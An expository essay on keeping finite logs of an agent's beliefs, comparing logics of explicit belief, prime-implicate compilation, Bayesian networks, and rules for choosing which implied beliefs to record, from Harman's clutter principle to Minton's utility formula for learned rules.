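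The logic allows a situation in which the fridge is both on and not on, and which leaves open whether the beer is cold. In that situation, "the fridge is on" is true. So is "if the fridge is on, the beer is cold", because logicians read it as "the fridge is not on or the beer is cold", and the first half is true. But "the beer is cold" is not true. Cynthia can therefore explicitly believe both entries in her log without explicitly believing that the beer is cold. The logic needs such situations to allow this, though they are hard to picture.

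Explicit beliefs then follow a relevance logic, in which a conclusion must share some subject matter with its premises. Cynthia need not believe that muons either are or are not leptons, since a situation can leave muons out. Contradictory beliefs also don't commit her to believing everything. If she stores both "the fridge is on" and "the fridge is not on", it doesn't follow that she believes Napoleon was Danish, because a situation can make both entries true and leave Napoleon's nationality open.

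Levesque's logic does not block the pattern that worried Chalmers, however. By its last axiom, an agent who explicitly believes *A* or explicitly believes *B* also explicitly believes "*A* or *B*". With "Bel" for explicit belief, this is

(Bel *A* ∨ Bel *B*) → Bel (*A* ∨ *B*).

Let *A* be *p*, which Cynthia believes, and let *B* be any sentence *q*. The left-hand side is true whatever *q* is, because an "or" statement is true if either half is true. So Cynthia explicitly believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. For example, she explicitly believes that the fridge is on or muons are leptons, although she has never heard of muons.

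### Adding awareness

According to *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988), an agent in Levesque's logic can fail to believe a logical truth only if it is unaware of some basic fact involved in that truth. Once all of Cynthia's situations give some answer about muons, she believes every logical truth about them, however long. An earlier paper with the same title (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) had already required, roughly, that an agent be aware of a concept before it can have any beliefs about it.

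In their logic, each agent is aware of a set of sentences, and its explicit beliefs are the implicit beliefs in that set. Suppose Cynthia is aware of every sentence about whether the fridge is on and the beer is cold, and of no others. "The fridge is on or muons are leptons" is true in every world she considers possible, so she believes it implicitly, but not explicitly, because she is not aware of it. For the same reason, she does not explicitly believe "*p* or *q*" for any *q* that she has never considered. Counting equivalent sentences once, she has eight explicit beliefs, however many other facts there are.

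One of the eight is that the beer is cold, even if she has never combined her two stored beliefs. An agent who is aware of every sentence in its vocabulary explicitly believes all the consequences it can express, so the student who doubts the four-squares theorem would count as believing it.

Fagin and Halpern's definition does allow smaller awareness sets. Lorini and Song explain in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness* that an agent may be aware of "*p* and *q*" without being aware of "*p* or *q*". We could take the theorem out of the student's set, but a student who is trying to refute it is surely aware of it. Fagin and Halpern also mention a reading on which an agent is aware of a sentence if it can compute whether the sentence is true within some limit on time or memory. In this sense the student would be unaware of the theorem, but the designer would have to choose the limit.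 Giordani argues in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* for dropping the definition of explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness.

The designer also needs a way to determine the awareness set. Lorini and Song compute it from the belief base, so that an agent is aware of a fact if at least one of its stored beliefs mentions that fact. The log then needs no separate list of concepts. To record that Cynthia has heard of muons but has no view about them, the log's keeper could add "muons are leptons or they are not" to her base, which makes her aware of muons without ruling out any possible world. Lorini and Song use the same technique in one of their proofs.

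### Belief as membership in the base

Lorini (2018), in *In Praise of Belief Bases*, has the simplest definition. An agent explicitly believes a sentence exactly when the sentence is in its base. It implicitly believes whatever is true in every situation compatible with the base and with the common ground, which is the information that all the agents take for granted. (These situations are ordinary ones that answer each question once.)

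Under this definition, explicitly believing one sentence never implies explicitly believing another. Cynthia explicitly believes each of her two entries, but not the single sentence that joins them with "and". She also does not explicitly believe "it is not the case that the fridge is not on", although it is equivalent to one of her entries. This is a sensible way to describe the database of a program such as AGENT0. It suits an observer's log less well, because a person or neural network may have no stored sentence to compare with the observer's wording. "The fridge is on" and "the fridge is running" might then count as two beliefs only because the observer wrote both.

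A log that covers several agents can store shared information once, in the common ground. In an example adapted from Lorini's, a guest's base contains only "the fridge is on". Cynthia's base contains that sentence and "the guest believes that the fridge is on". The common ground contains "if the fridge is on, the beer is cold". Both the guest and Cynthia implicitly believe that the beer is cold, and Cynthia also implicitly believes that the guest implicitly believes it. The log does not need an entry for any of these conclusions.

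Lorini and Romero (2019), in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, recommend describing an agent by a belief base, a desire base and an intention base, which is close to an attitude log. They have in mind robots that track what people believe. Standard logics of belief represent only what the robot thinks a person could infer with enough time, whereas a base also represents what the robot thinks the person actually believes. Bases are also easier to update when one agent learns something privately, because the program only adds it to that agent's base. In the usual logic of changing beliefs, the program has to copy the whole model for each private message, with one version for those who got the message and another for those who didn't, so the model can grow exponentially with the number of messages.

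### Giving the agent its own rules

Neither Lorini's definition nor Levesque's counts "the beer is cold" as an explicit belief of Cynthia's, although she could quickly infer it. *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984) describes an agent with a set of initial beliefs and a process for deriving some, but not necessarily all, of their consequences. The agent believes whatever this process produces.

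Suppose Cynthia's only rule is to infer *B* from *A* and "if *A* then *B*". She then infers that the beer is cold, and nothing more. She does not believe "the fridge is on or muons are leptons", because she has no rule for adding an "or". If she had such a rule with no limit on its use, she would again have infinitely many beliefs. Konolige's model can also account for limited resources, for example by allowing only proofs of up to five steps.

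Kaplan and Schubert (2000) replace the rules with any finite computation that meets certain constraints. They show that one agent can then reason correctly about another's beliefs by running the other's computation. An observer could store Cynthia's base and her method of reasoning, and answer a question about her beliefs by running that method on the base. This is realistic for a program whose code the observer has, but for a person the observer would have to guess the method, and a wrong guess could wrongly add or omit any number of beliefs.

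The table shows each definition applied to Cynthia's two entries. For Levesque's definition, we assume her situations are all those in which both entries are true. For Fagin and Halpern's, we assume she is aware of every sentence about the fridge and the beer and of nothing else. For Konolige's, we assume she has the one rule just described.

| Does Cynthia explicitly believe that … | Levesque | Fagin and Halpern | Lorini | Konolige |
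|---|---|---|---|---|
| the fridge is on? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the fridge is on, and if it is on, the beer is cold? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| the beer is cold? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| the fridge is on or muons are leptons? | Yes | No | No | No |
| muons are leptons or they are not? | No | No | No | No |

All five sentences follow from her two entries, so a program that answers questions about implied beliefs would return yes for each. A designer can use that program with any of the definitions. The choice of definition matters when readers of the log want to know whether Cynthia already had the belief or would have to work it out.

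### What it costs to derive an answer

A base saves space but can take a long time to consult. The simplest way to test whether a conclusion follows is to look through every possible situation for one that makes the base true and the conclusion false. Sixty yes/no facts allow more than 10^18 situations, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 36 years. Real programs are much faster on most bases because they can rule out many situations at once. But all known algorithms take time exponential in the size of the base in the worst case, as Manoj K. (2011) notes in *An Incremental Knowledge Compilation in First Order Logic*. The problem is co-NP-complete, so a method that solved it quickly for every base would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

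Deriving beliefs is probably harder when they include beliefs about other agents' beliefs. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, proved that deciding whether a sentence of his logic can be true is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as co-NP-complete ones, and probably harder, though they need only a moderate amount of memory.

Levesque's weaker notion of what follows takes much less computation to check. His method requires both the base and the question to be written as clauses, which are basic facts or their negations joined by "or". Cynthia's entries become "*p*" and "not *p* or *q*", where *p* is that the fridge is on and *q* is that the beer is cold. A clause follows in Levesque's sense if it contains all the parts of some stored clause. "*p* or muons are leptons" follows because it contains "*p*". "*q*" does not follow because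 it contains neither stored clause in full. If the question has several clauses joined by "and", each has to follow. Levesque showed that the check takes time at most proportional to the length of the base multiplied by the length of the question.

The test is fast because it never combines two stored clauses, which is also why it misses "the beer is cold". Any consequence it finds also follows in ordinary logic, so it suits a log where answers are needed immediately and missing some consequences is tolerable.

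### Prime implicates

Another option is to combine the clauses in advance into prime implicates. A prime implicate is a clause that follows from the base when no shorter clause made from some of its parts does. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) defines a list of prime implicates as one where every clause that follows from the base contains all the parts of some listed clause, and no listed clause contains another.

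Suppose Cynthia also believes that if the beer is cold, her guests will drink it. Let *r* stand for "her guests will drink the beer." A program can find the prime implicates in four steps.

1. Write the base as clauses: "*p*", "not *p* or *q*", and "not *q* or *r*".
2. Combine "*p*" with "not *p* or *q*". Since *p* rules out "not *p*", this leaves "*q*".
3. Combine "*q*" with "not *q* or *r*" in the same way, which leaves "*r*".
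4. Delete every clause that contains a shorter one. "Not *p* or *q*" contains "*q*", and "not *q* or *r*" contains "*r*", so both go.

The list is now *p*, *q* and *r*. Three facts give eight possible situations, and the whole list is true in only one of them, so by the counting formula the three entries imply 2^(8 − 1) = 128 propositions. Chalmers's "*p* or something" beliefs can all be derived from the single entry *p*.

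Levesque's quick test now finds every clause that follows in ordinary logic, apart from trivial ones about facts that the list does not mention, such as "muons are leptons or they are not". The clause "*q*" failed against the original base but passes against the new list because the program has already combined the clauses needed to derive it. Researchers call this advance work knowledge compilation. *Prime Implicates and Prime Implicants* (2014) explains that the program does a lot of work once and makes up for it by doing less on later questions. The paper extends prime implicates to a modal logic, which has operators like "believes that", because deriving consequences there usually takes even more computation.

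A program can also use the compiled list to check quickly whether two logs agree, because two bases with the same consequences have the same prime implicates. A designer can remove a topic without losing what the base implied about everything else, by deleting each prime implicate that mentions the topic. If readers don't care about the temperature of the beer, removing *q* from Cynthia's list leaves *p* and *r*. Deleting every entry that mentions *q* from the original base would have left only *p*, and lost the conclusion that the guests will drink the beer.

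### Losing the reasons

Compilation preserves what Cynthia's beliefs imply but not how they support one another. Someone who had checked the fridge, felt a bottle and watched the guests drink would have the same three entries, *p*, *q* and *r*, without having thought about what follows from a working fridge. The list still implies "if the fridge is on, the beer is cold", but only because it includes the belief that the beer is cold. For the same reason, it also implies "if the fridge is not on, the beer is cold", which Cynthia would find odd to say.

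The original base shows why Cynthia expects her guests to drink the beer, but the compiled list does not. Chalmers's reason logging would need the original entries, and so would anyone who later had to retract one. If Cynthia found that the fridge was off, she could not tell from the compiled list that she should reconsider her beliefs about the beer.

The list also does not show which beliefs Cynthia had already formed. In Lorini's terms, compiling the base leaves her implicit beliefs unchanged but alters her explicit ones, adding *q* and *r* and removing both conditionals. A careful designer would therefore keep the original base as the record of what she believes and use the prime implicates only as an index for answering questions.

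### When the compiled list grows

Prime implicates shortened Cynthia's log, but they can also make a log much longer. Suppose she believes that at least one of her ten housemates drank the last beer. She also has three conditional beliefs about each housemate. For example, she believes that if Ann drank it, then Ann came home early, left a glass in the sink, and is asleep. Recording these beliefs as stated takes 31 entries.

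We can derive a clause by choosing one statement about each housemate, either that the person drank the beer or one of the three results, and joining the ten choices with "or". One such clause begins "Ann came home early, or Bob drank the beer, or Carl is asleep". Each clause must be true, since somebody drank the beer, and none contains another. There are 4^10 = 1,048,576 of them, and the thirty conditionals bring the compiled list to 1,048,606 entries. Darwiche and Marquis give the general pattern, which dates from 1978. With *k* housemates and *m* results for each, the base has *mk* + 1 entries and (*m* + 1)^*k* + *mk* prime implicates.

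Another compiled form may stay small where the set of prime implicates does not. The statement "an odd number of these ten switches are on" has 512 prime implicates, and the number doubles with each extra switch. A decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that tests one switch at a time, only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so its size grows in proportion to the number of switches. However, Darwiche and Marquis cite a proof that some bases have no compiled form that is both reasonably short and allows quick checks of whether a clause follows, unless a conjecture that most complexity theorists accept is false. They also note that the most powerful compiled forms are not suitable for people to read, so they can't serve as the main text of a log.

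When a log is kept over time, every new belief can also change the list. Manoj K. describes a method that computes the new prime implicates from the old ones instead of starting again, but this cannot help when the new list is itself enormous. If Cynthia had recorded the thirty conditionals first, her compiled list would have had thirty entries. Recording that somebody drank the beer would then have added more than a million.

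### Schema entries

Prime implicates work on a fixed list of yes/no facts, so they cannot cover Cynthia's endless series of beliefs about how few beers she has. A schema entry uses a placeholder to record such a series in one line, such as "for every number *n* greater than 4, Cynthia believes that there are fewer than *n* beers" or "for every proposition *x*, Cynthia believes that the fridge is on or *x*". Logicians use schemas for the same purpose. The usual axioms for whole numbers include a schema for proof by induction, which gives one axiom for each property that the language can express.

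The designer has to specify what the placeholder *x* can stand for. If it can be any proposition, Cynthia again has beliefs about muons. Restricting *x* to facts that appear in her base, as Lorini and Song's definition of awareness would suggest, keeps the belief "the fridge is on or the beer is cold" and excludes beliefs about muons.

The position of "for every" also matters. The entry above is the observer's general statement about many of Cynthia's beliefs. "Cynthia believes that for every *x*, the fridge is on or *x*" would record a single belief about all propositions, which she may never have had. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, work with statements of this second kind, where "for every" is inside the belief. They extend Fagin and Halpern's logic to express that an agent knows there are facts it is unaware of. No list of specific facts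 could record this, because the agent would have to be aware of a fact to know that it was unaware of it. Their revised logic also covers agents who are unsure whether they are aware of everything.

A schema also has a drawback. To answer a question about a sentence, a program has to check whether the sentence matches the pattern, and possibly whether it follows from several matching sentences together. For Cynthia's beers this takes one comparison of numbers, but no program can decide in every case whether a sentence follows from the axioms of arithmetic.

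### A base for credences

A full log of credences for ten yes/no facts needs 1,023 numbers. A Bayesian network needs fewer when most of the facts do not depend directly on one another. It stores a probability for each fact given the facts it depends on directly, and a program calculates any other credence when someone asks.

In the simplest network, a chain, each fact depends only on the one before it. In a chain of ten facts, the first needs one number, and each of the other nine needs two, one for when the previous fact is true and one for when it is false. The whole chain therefore needs 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 numbers.

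The first three links of Cynthia's chain might have these credences.

| Fact | Credence |
|---|---|
| The fridge is on | 0.8 |
| The beer is cold, if the fridge is on | 0.95 |
| The beer is cold, if the fridge is off | 0.1 |
| The guests drink the beer, if it is cold | 0.9 |
| The guests drink the beer, if it is warm | 0.3 |

Her credence that the beer is cold is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. Her credence that the guests drink it is then 0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.3 = 0.768. The network also determines her credence in disjunctions. Her credence that the fridge is on or the beer is cold is exactly 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, whereas her credence that the fridge is on only limited it to a range.

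The saving depends on the chain matching her beliefs. The chain implies that once she knows whether the beer is cold, learning about the fridge would not change her mind about the guests. If she thinks the fridge being off means a power cut, and that a power cut would send the guests home, the log needs another link and two more numbers. If every fact depends directly on all the earlier ones, the network needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 numbers, the same as the full log. A program needs only a few multiplications per link to do the calculation on a chain, but it can take exponentially long on a densely linked network.

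## Choosing which implied beliefs to write down

A program can derive an implied belief when someone asks for it, but some are worth writing down in advance. An agent saves time by storing a result it would otherwise keep deriving, and a person reading a log wants to see the important conclusions without asking for each one. Chalmers suggests three ways to get a finite log from a system with infinitely many attitudes. The log could contain only occurrent attitudes, only the most significant attitudes "on some scale", or only those that meet a criterion someone searches for. He does not specify the scale. Philosophers and engineers have proposed other rules that a log's designer can use, though most are for deciding what an agent should believe or store.

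### Only active attitudes

Under the first rule, line 2 of the chess log is recorded because the program judges that Qf8 will win. "If I move Qf8, I will not lose" is left out unless the program judges it separately. The rule is attractive mainly because a system can do only finite processing in a finite time, so it cannot make infinitely many separate judgments. The designer also doesn't have to settle which tacit beliefs count as beliefs.

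A finite log can still be too long to read. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest sparse autoencoder has roughly 100 active units per token, so a log with one entry for each would reach about a million entries after 10,000 tokens.

The observer also needs a test of which propositions are active. An activation that carries the information that the fridge is on also carries the information that the fridge is on or it is raining, and a probe could be trained to find either. If a successful probe were enough for an entry, the record would again include endless "or" beliefs. The observer can avoid this by giving the second proposition its own entry only when there is evidence that the system does something with it that it would not do with the first.

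A more serious problem is that a stored bias may never have been active. Suppose a model that screens loan applications has come to believe that people from a certain town don't repay their loans. Until someone from that town applies, the belief doesn't affect what the model does and won't appear in a log of active attitudes, so an auditor who reads the log before the bank starts using the model gets no warning. (The active subgraph in Li and colleagues' system has the same gap.) Some biases may never appear in the log at all. For example, training might have taught the model to give less weight to the incomes of applicants from that town, without the model ever judging anything about them.

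### Attitudes that change behavior

One way to define "significant" is by experiment. The observer removes a belief, runs the agent again and measures how much its behavior changes. If the change exceeds some threshold, the observer logs the belief. With this rule, the observer can find the loan model's bias before it affects any real applicant, as long as the tests include someone from that town. The rule also leaves out most trivial consequences, since removing "the fridge is on or muons are leptons" would not change what Cynthia does.

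But removal is not a clear test for a belief that the agent can easily derive. If the observer deletes "the beer is cold" and leaves Cynthia's two stored beliefs in place, she can infer it again when she needs it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman proposes, as a principle of good reasoning, that people should not give up a belief they can immediately and rationally reinstate. To keep the belief out, the observer would also have to remove one of the stored beliefs, and then could not tell which removal had caused the change.

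Two beliefs can also each be enough to produce the same decision. A chess program may reject a move because it would lose the queen and also because it would allow checkmate. If the observer removes only one of these beliefs, the program still rejects the move, so that belief seems not to matter. Removing both would show that they affect the decision.

Small effects cause a similar problem. Suppose the loan model has 100 slightly unfavorable beliefs about one group, and each lowers the group's approval rate by 0.2 percentage points. With a threshold of one point, none of them gets an entry in the log. But if the effects add up, they lower the approval rate by 20 points, and the log has no record of the cause.

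The observer could remove beliefs in groups, but 30 candidates form more than a billion groups. Even testing one belief at a time, a million candidates on a thousand prompts each would take about 32 years of computing time at one second per run. That work could be spread over many machines, but even a few beliefs imply far more than a million others, so someone has to choose the candidates first.

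### Attitudes that improve predictions

Significance could instead mean how much an entry helps a reader predict the agent's next action. The observer can measure this in bits by dividing the probability of the action the agent actually takes, given the entry, by its probability without the entry, and taking the base-2 logarithm of the result.

Suppose the chess program has 32 legal moves, and the reader doesn't play chess. Without a log, the reader gives each move a probability of 1/32. After reading lines 1 and 2, the reader gives Qf8 a probability of 1/2. This is 16 times higher, so the two lines provide 4 bits of information. Line 3 then raises the probability to nearly 1, which adds nearly one more bit.

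This method does not require changing the agent. The observer can compare many candidate entries with one record of the agent's behavior, which takes much less work than removing beliefs one by one.

However, the score depends on what the log already contains. If line 3 goes in first, it gets all 5 bits, and lines 1 and 2 add nothing. A designer who wanted the shortest log that predicts the next move would keep only "Goal: I move Qf8", which would neither explain that move nor help predict the one after it. Lines 1 and 2 also add little separately. This reader can't predict the move just from knowing that the program wants to win. Knowing only that Qf8 would win isn't enough either, because the program might be letting a beginner beat it. The observer therefore has to score some entries together, and again there are too many combinations to try them all.

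A good score also doesn't show that the agent used the belief. If the program copied Qf8 from a stored game, line 2 would predict the move just as well, even though the belief had no part in producing it. Removing the judgment would reveal this, because the program would still play Qf8.

For implied beliefs, the score depends as much on the reader's limits as on the agent's attitudes. A reader who could instantly derive everything that follows from the log would gain nothing from having implied beliefs written down. A chess master may not need "if I move Qf8, I will not be checkmated next move", while a beginner might find it very useful. This criterion therefore gives different logs for different readers.

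### Answers to questions

Chalmers's third suggestion is to search for all the attitudes that meet a given criterion. An auditor of the loan model might search for everything it believes about repayment in particular towns. The search can find a bias that has never been active, and nobody has to decide in advance how important each belief is.

A search can still return too much. If Cynthia's base contains "the fridge is on", a request for every implied belief about the fridge matches "the fridge is on or it is raining" and every other belief that joins "the fridge is on" to another statement with "or". The program could leave these out by returning only prime implicates. It could also accept only yes-or-no questions.

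The more basic difficulty is that the auditor has to think of the question. Someone worried about bias by race or sex might never ask about towns. Asking may also create the belief. A model asked whether people from a town repay their loans may form a view on the spot, as people do when asked whether 112 is divisible by 3. A careful log would therefore mark such an entry as an answer to a question, with the time, rather than as something the model already believed.

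### Clutter and junk beliefs

Harman's best-known rule about what to believe is that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". He used it to argue against the view that people ought to believe everything their beliefs imply. Memory and attention are limited, and someone who kept inferring "or" statements from a belief about a fridge would waste both. Harman also holds that we should add a new belief only if we are interested in whether it is true.

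*In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) sets out and criticizes a more exact form of the rule, from the philosopher Jane Friedman. A subject is "junk" for someone at a given time if having beliefs or knowledge about it would serve none of that person's interests. Friedman identifies a subject by a question, such as whether it will rain in Miami. If that question is junk for someone, so are both its answers, that it will rain and that it won't. Friedman's rule is that a person must not believe a proposition that is junk for them.

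Junk beliefs include more than logical trivia. A surprising theorem with a long proof is junk for someone with no use for it, and a belief can be junk even when the evidence for it is good. Friedman concludes that what we ought to believe depends on our interests as well as our evidence.

Balcerak Jackson and colleagues argue that the rule is too strong. Suppose you have good evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbor will take an umbrella to work. You don't care whether your neighbor takes one, but the question crosses your mind. The answer is obvious, and it seems absurd to say that you must not accept it. A defender of the rule could reply that considering the question gives you an interest in it. But then nothing that crosses your mind would count as junk, and the rule would no longer have anything to do with practical interests.

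They also object to applying the rule to beliefs that people already have. Years after moving to a house with a different stove, someone may still remember that one burner on the old stove ran hot. The fact is now useless to them, but remembering it doesn't seem wrong. So they read Friedman's rule as a rule about forming beliefs, and think it fails even then.

Balcerak Jackson and colleagues think a rule against clutter should apply to questions. On their view, a person shouldn't ask or consider a junk question, but once it has come up, they may answer it as the evidence suggests. They discuss one of Friedman's own cases, in which someone has an hour or so to count the windows of the Chrysler Building in New York and sees people going in and out of Grand Central Station nearby. Friedman says the person shouldn't form beliefs about those people, because that could spoil the count. Balcerak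 Jackson and colleagues reply that most of the distraction comes earlier, from wondering about the people and watching the entrance, and that forming the belief at the end may take hardly any effort.

In another of their examples, the instructions for finding hidden money are scattered through a library book of bird trivia. Anyone who wants the money has to read the whole book carefully, and will pick up facts about birds on the way. Remembering those facts is fine, but stopping to wonder which of two species lays more eggs wastes time.

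These rules are about what an agent ought to believe or consider, whereas an observer's log records what it does believe. If the loan model has picked up thousands of useless beliefs, an observer who leaves them out because the model should not have them makes the model look better organized than it is. The observer can still leave out junk, but should decide what counts as junk by the interests of the people who read the log. Whether a model treats two towns differently may be irrelevant to its goal of processing applications quickly, but it matters to the model's auditor.

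Applying the rule to questions also makes a log easier to interpret. Suppose the designer lists 500 questions that matter to the bank's auditors and records the model's answer to each, including "no view". If the log has no entry about a town, the auditor knows that nobody asked about it. If the log contained only answers someone found interesting, a missing entry could also mean that the model had no view or that its view seemed too ordinary to record.

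### Conclusions the agent could feasibly reach

Harman's rule excludes useless conclusions but not difficult ones. The student looking for a counterexample to the four-squares theorem is certainly interested in whether it is true, so the designer needs a rule about difficulty to keep the theorem out of the student's log.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak held that an agent with beliefs and desires must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that appear useful to it. An agent that made none would not really have beliefs, and no physical system could make them all. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even this computer could not finish the table for 138 logically independent beliefs in 20 billion years.

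This suggests logging only the consequences that the agent could feasibly derive, given its time, memory and methods. Under this rule, "the beer is cold" stays in Cynthia's log, but the four-squares theorem is left out of the student's.

Each of Cynthia's "or" beliefs about facts she has heard of is very easy to derive, so feasibility alone does not make the log finite. Cherniak's condition that the inference should appear useful does more to exclude these beliefs. The designer therefore needs to filter easy consequences by interest and hard ones by difficulty.

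What an agent can feasibly derive also varies with the occasion. The chess program may find a six-move checkmate in a minute but not in a second. An entry would have to state the limit, for example "can derive this within one second", and the observer would have to measure it.

The difficulty of one option can also be a poor reason for choosing another. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, discusses Harman's repeated argument that one of two methods for revising beliefs is too hard, so the other must be the rational one, and treats it as a lesson in the pitfalls of such reasoning. A log's designer could easily make a similar mistake by concluding that a particular short list is right because nobody can record everything an agent's beliefs imply.

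### What human readers infer

Psychologists have studied which implied propositions people add to memory when they read. In experiments published in 1986, Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff gave people short passages, including one in which an actress falls from the fourteenth story during filming. They then asked the readers whether the word "dead" had appeared in the passage, which it had not. Readers who had inferred and stored that the actress died should have been slower to say no, or more likely to say yes by mistake. The results suggested that readers stored this prediction only weakly, perhaps as little more than the idea that something bad had happened.

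McKoon and Ratcliff argued in 1992 that readers make very few inferences unless they have a special reason to make more. Readers make only the inferences that rest on easily available information or that they need to connect nearby sentences. For example, they work out who "she" is, but don't build a full picture of the scene.

Arthur Graesser, Murray Singer and Tom Trabasso replied in 1994 that readers also look for explanations. They divided the inferences that a story allows into thirteen classes and predicted that readers normally make six of them while reading. The six include inferences about what caused an event, what a character ultimately wants and how the character feels. The others include inferences about what will happen next and which tool a character used. Some of their evidence came from tests in which people quickly decided whether a string of letters was a word. Reading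 about an action helped people more with words related to the character's reason for it than with words related to how the character carried it out.

The two sides disagree about explanations, but both expect readers to leave out most predictions and details. A log written for people could likewise record the causes and goals behind an action and leave its consequences for a program to derive. Line 1 of the chess log explains the move, so the log would include it.

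There are two reasons for caution. First, these experiments measure responses to single words, so a slow response to "dead" shows that something related to death was active, but not that the reader had stored the proposition that the actress was dead. Second, people reading a story have different needs from people checking a loan model. An auditor may care more about what the model will do next than about why it made its last decision.

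### Minton's test for stored results

In the 1980s, engineers faced the problem of choosing which implied beliefs to record when they built programs that learned from their own reasoning. One was PRODIGY, a planner that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. After working on a problem, it explains why one of its choices succeeded or failed and turns the explanation into a rule for similar choices later. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, points out that this method can learn only what the program's existing knowledge already implies. Each new rule therefore records an implied belief.

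The book under review, by PRODIGY's developer Steven Minton, gives a test for which rules to keep. Engineers had usually considered a rule worth having if its conditions were simple to state. Minton objected that this ignores what the rule costs to use, because the program has to check whether a rule applies even when it turns out not to. He measured a rule's utility as

utility = average saving × frequency of use − cost of checking.

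The table applies this to two stored results that each save half a second when they apply.

| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved when it applies | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Share of steps on which it applies | 10% | 2% |
| Average saving per step | 0.05 s | 0.01 s |
| Cost of checking, per step | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| Utility per step | +0.03 s | −0.01 s |

Over 10,000 steps, storing A saves 300 seconds and storing B wastes 100 seconds. With these timings, a result is worth storing only if it applies on more than 4% of steps.

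The formula excludes trivial consequences without a separate definition of triviality. Cynthia could derive "the fridge is on or it is raining" almost instantly, so storing it saves her very little work, and she will hardly ever need it. Checking for it still takes some effort, so its utility is negative. The same is true of all the other "or" beliefs.

The test worked well in Minton's experiments. PRODIGY learned rules for stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. It monitored each rule in use and discarded those that took more time than they were estimated to save, typically keeping only about 20%. According to Zito-Wolf, the remaining rules made the program two to three times faster, close to the speedup from handwritten rules. Most of the useful rules came from choices that had failed or goals that had interfered with each other, though Zito-Wolf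 notes that this may be partly because of the problems Minton chose.

Minton's formula measures speed, so a designer using it can leave out a belief that matters for some other reason. A factory robot might need "opening this valve releases gas" only once in a million steps, and storing the fact might save no time. The designer could instead measure how much harm the belief is expected to prevent. If forgetting the fact would cause $10 million of damage on that one step, remembering it is worth an average of $10 per step. But somebody has to estimate the damage. For an observer's log, the designer would have to count the reader's time instead of the agent's.

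### Correct results that make a program slower

A stored result can be true and relevant and still make a program perform worse. In *The Role of Forgetting in Learning*, Markovitch and Scott describe experiments with a program that learned to find paths through a space of possible states. Most of what it learned had negative value, although it was correct and came from solving similar problems. The value of each item depended on what else the program had stored, and deleting items at random sometimes improved performance substantially.

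One cause is what Francis and Ram, in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, call swamping, in which the cost of checking a growing store outweighs the searching it saves. In their model, a program without rules examines *N* states to solve a problem, and one with rules examines a smaller number, *M*. Looking up the possible actions costs *a* at each state, and checking all the rules costs *r*. The rules do more harm than good when

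(*N* − *M*) × *a* < *M* × *r*.

Suppose a problem takes eight steps to solve, with three choices at each step. A program that has learned no rules examines about 3^8 = 6,561 states. Suppose learned rules reduce this to 100, and that looking up the actions takes one millisecond per state. The rules then save 6,461 milliseconds. If checking one rule takes 0.1 milliseconds, each rule adds 10 milliseconds over the 100 states. With 646 rules, the program is only 1 millisecond faster than it was without rules, and with 647 it is 9 milliseconds slower.

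Francis and Ram compare this with case-based reasoning, in which a program finds a similar old problem and adapts its solution. Such a program searches its store once per problem instead of once per state. With the same figures, each stored case adds only 0.1 milliseconds per problem, so the store could hold more than 64,000 cases before searching it took more time than it saved. An agent that keeps a log can do the same by consulting the log at the start of a task instead of at every step. A good index also helps, because the agent then doesn't have to check every entry.

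Another option is to keep a result but limit when the agent uses it. In *Information Filtering*, Markovitch and Scott describe Lassy, a system that stored results it had already proved in order to speed up a logic program. The stored results caused trouble when the program was trying to prove something that was probably unprovable, so a filter blocked their use in those cases. Similarly, a log entry can be worth keeping for human readers even if the agent would do better to ignore it.

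*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* later described a way to learn rules so that using one provably takes no more computation than the problem-solving it replaces. This limits how much any single rule can slow the agent down, but the designer still has to decide how many rules to keep.

Deleting a result is safe only if the agent can get it back. PRODIGY can search again if it discards a rule, and Cynthia can derive "the beer is cold" again from her stored beliefs. A program that relies entirely on old cases may be unable to solve a problem after deleting the relevant case. Smyth and Keane, in *Remembering To Forget*, therefore propose a deletion policy designed to preserve the system's competence. Similarly, an observer can delete a log entry that follows from the others and lose only the time it takes to derive it again, but deleting any other entry may remove the only record of that belief.

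### Measuring the value of an entry

The savings in Minton's formula are hard to estimate. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, criticize PRODIGY for using a single example to estimate how much a rule saves and for assuming that rules do not affect one another. If two rules each prevent the same useless search, for example, adding their savings counts the benefit twice. They report that these shortcuts could make PRODIGY up to ten times slower than it was without learned rules.

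Gratch and DeJong thought that running each problem with and without each candidate rule would take too much computation. Their system, COMPOSER, solves each problem once and records where each candidate rule would have applied, without letting the candidates affect the search. It then identifies the parts of the search each rule would have avoided, and subtracts the time spent checking the rule from the time those parts took.

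COMPOSER adopts a rule only when it has enough evidence that the rule helps. It keeps collecting examples until their number, *n*, satisfies

*n* > *a*² × (*s* / *m*)²,

where *m* is the average utility so far, *s* is its standard deviation, and *a* depends on how confident the designer wants to be. For 90% confidence, *a* is about 1.645.

If we treat each step as one example, the system needs about 68 examples to accept result A in the earlier table, which has an average utility of 0.03 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.15. It needs about 133 to reject result B, which has an average of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.07. An entry whose true value is close to zero could take thousands of examples to accept or reject.

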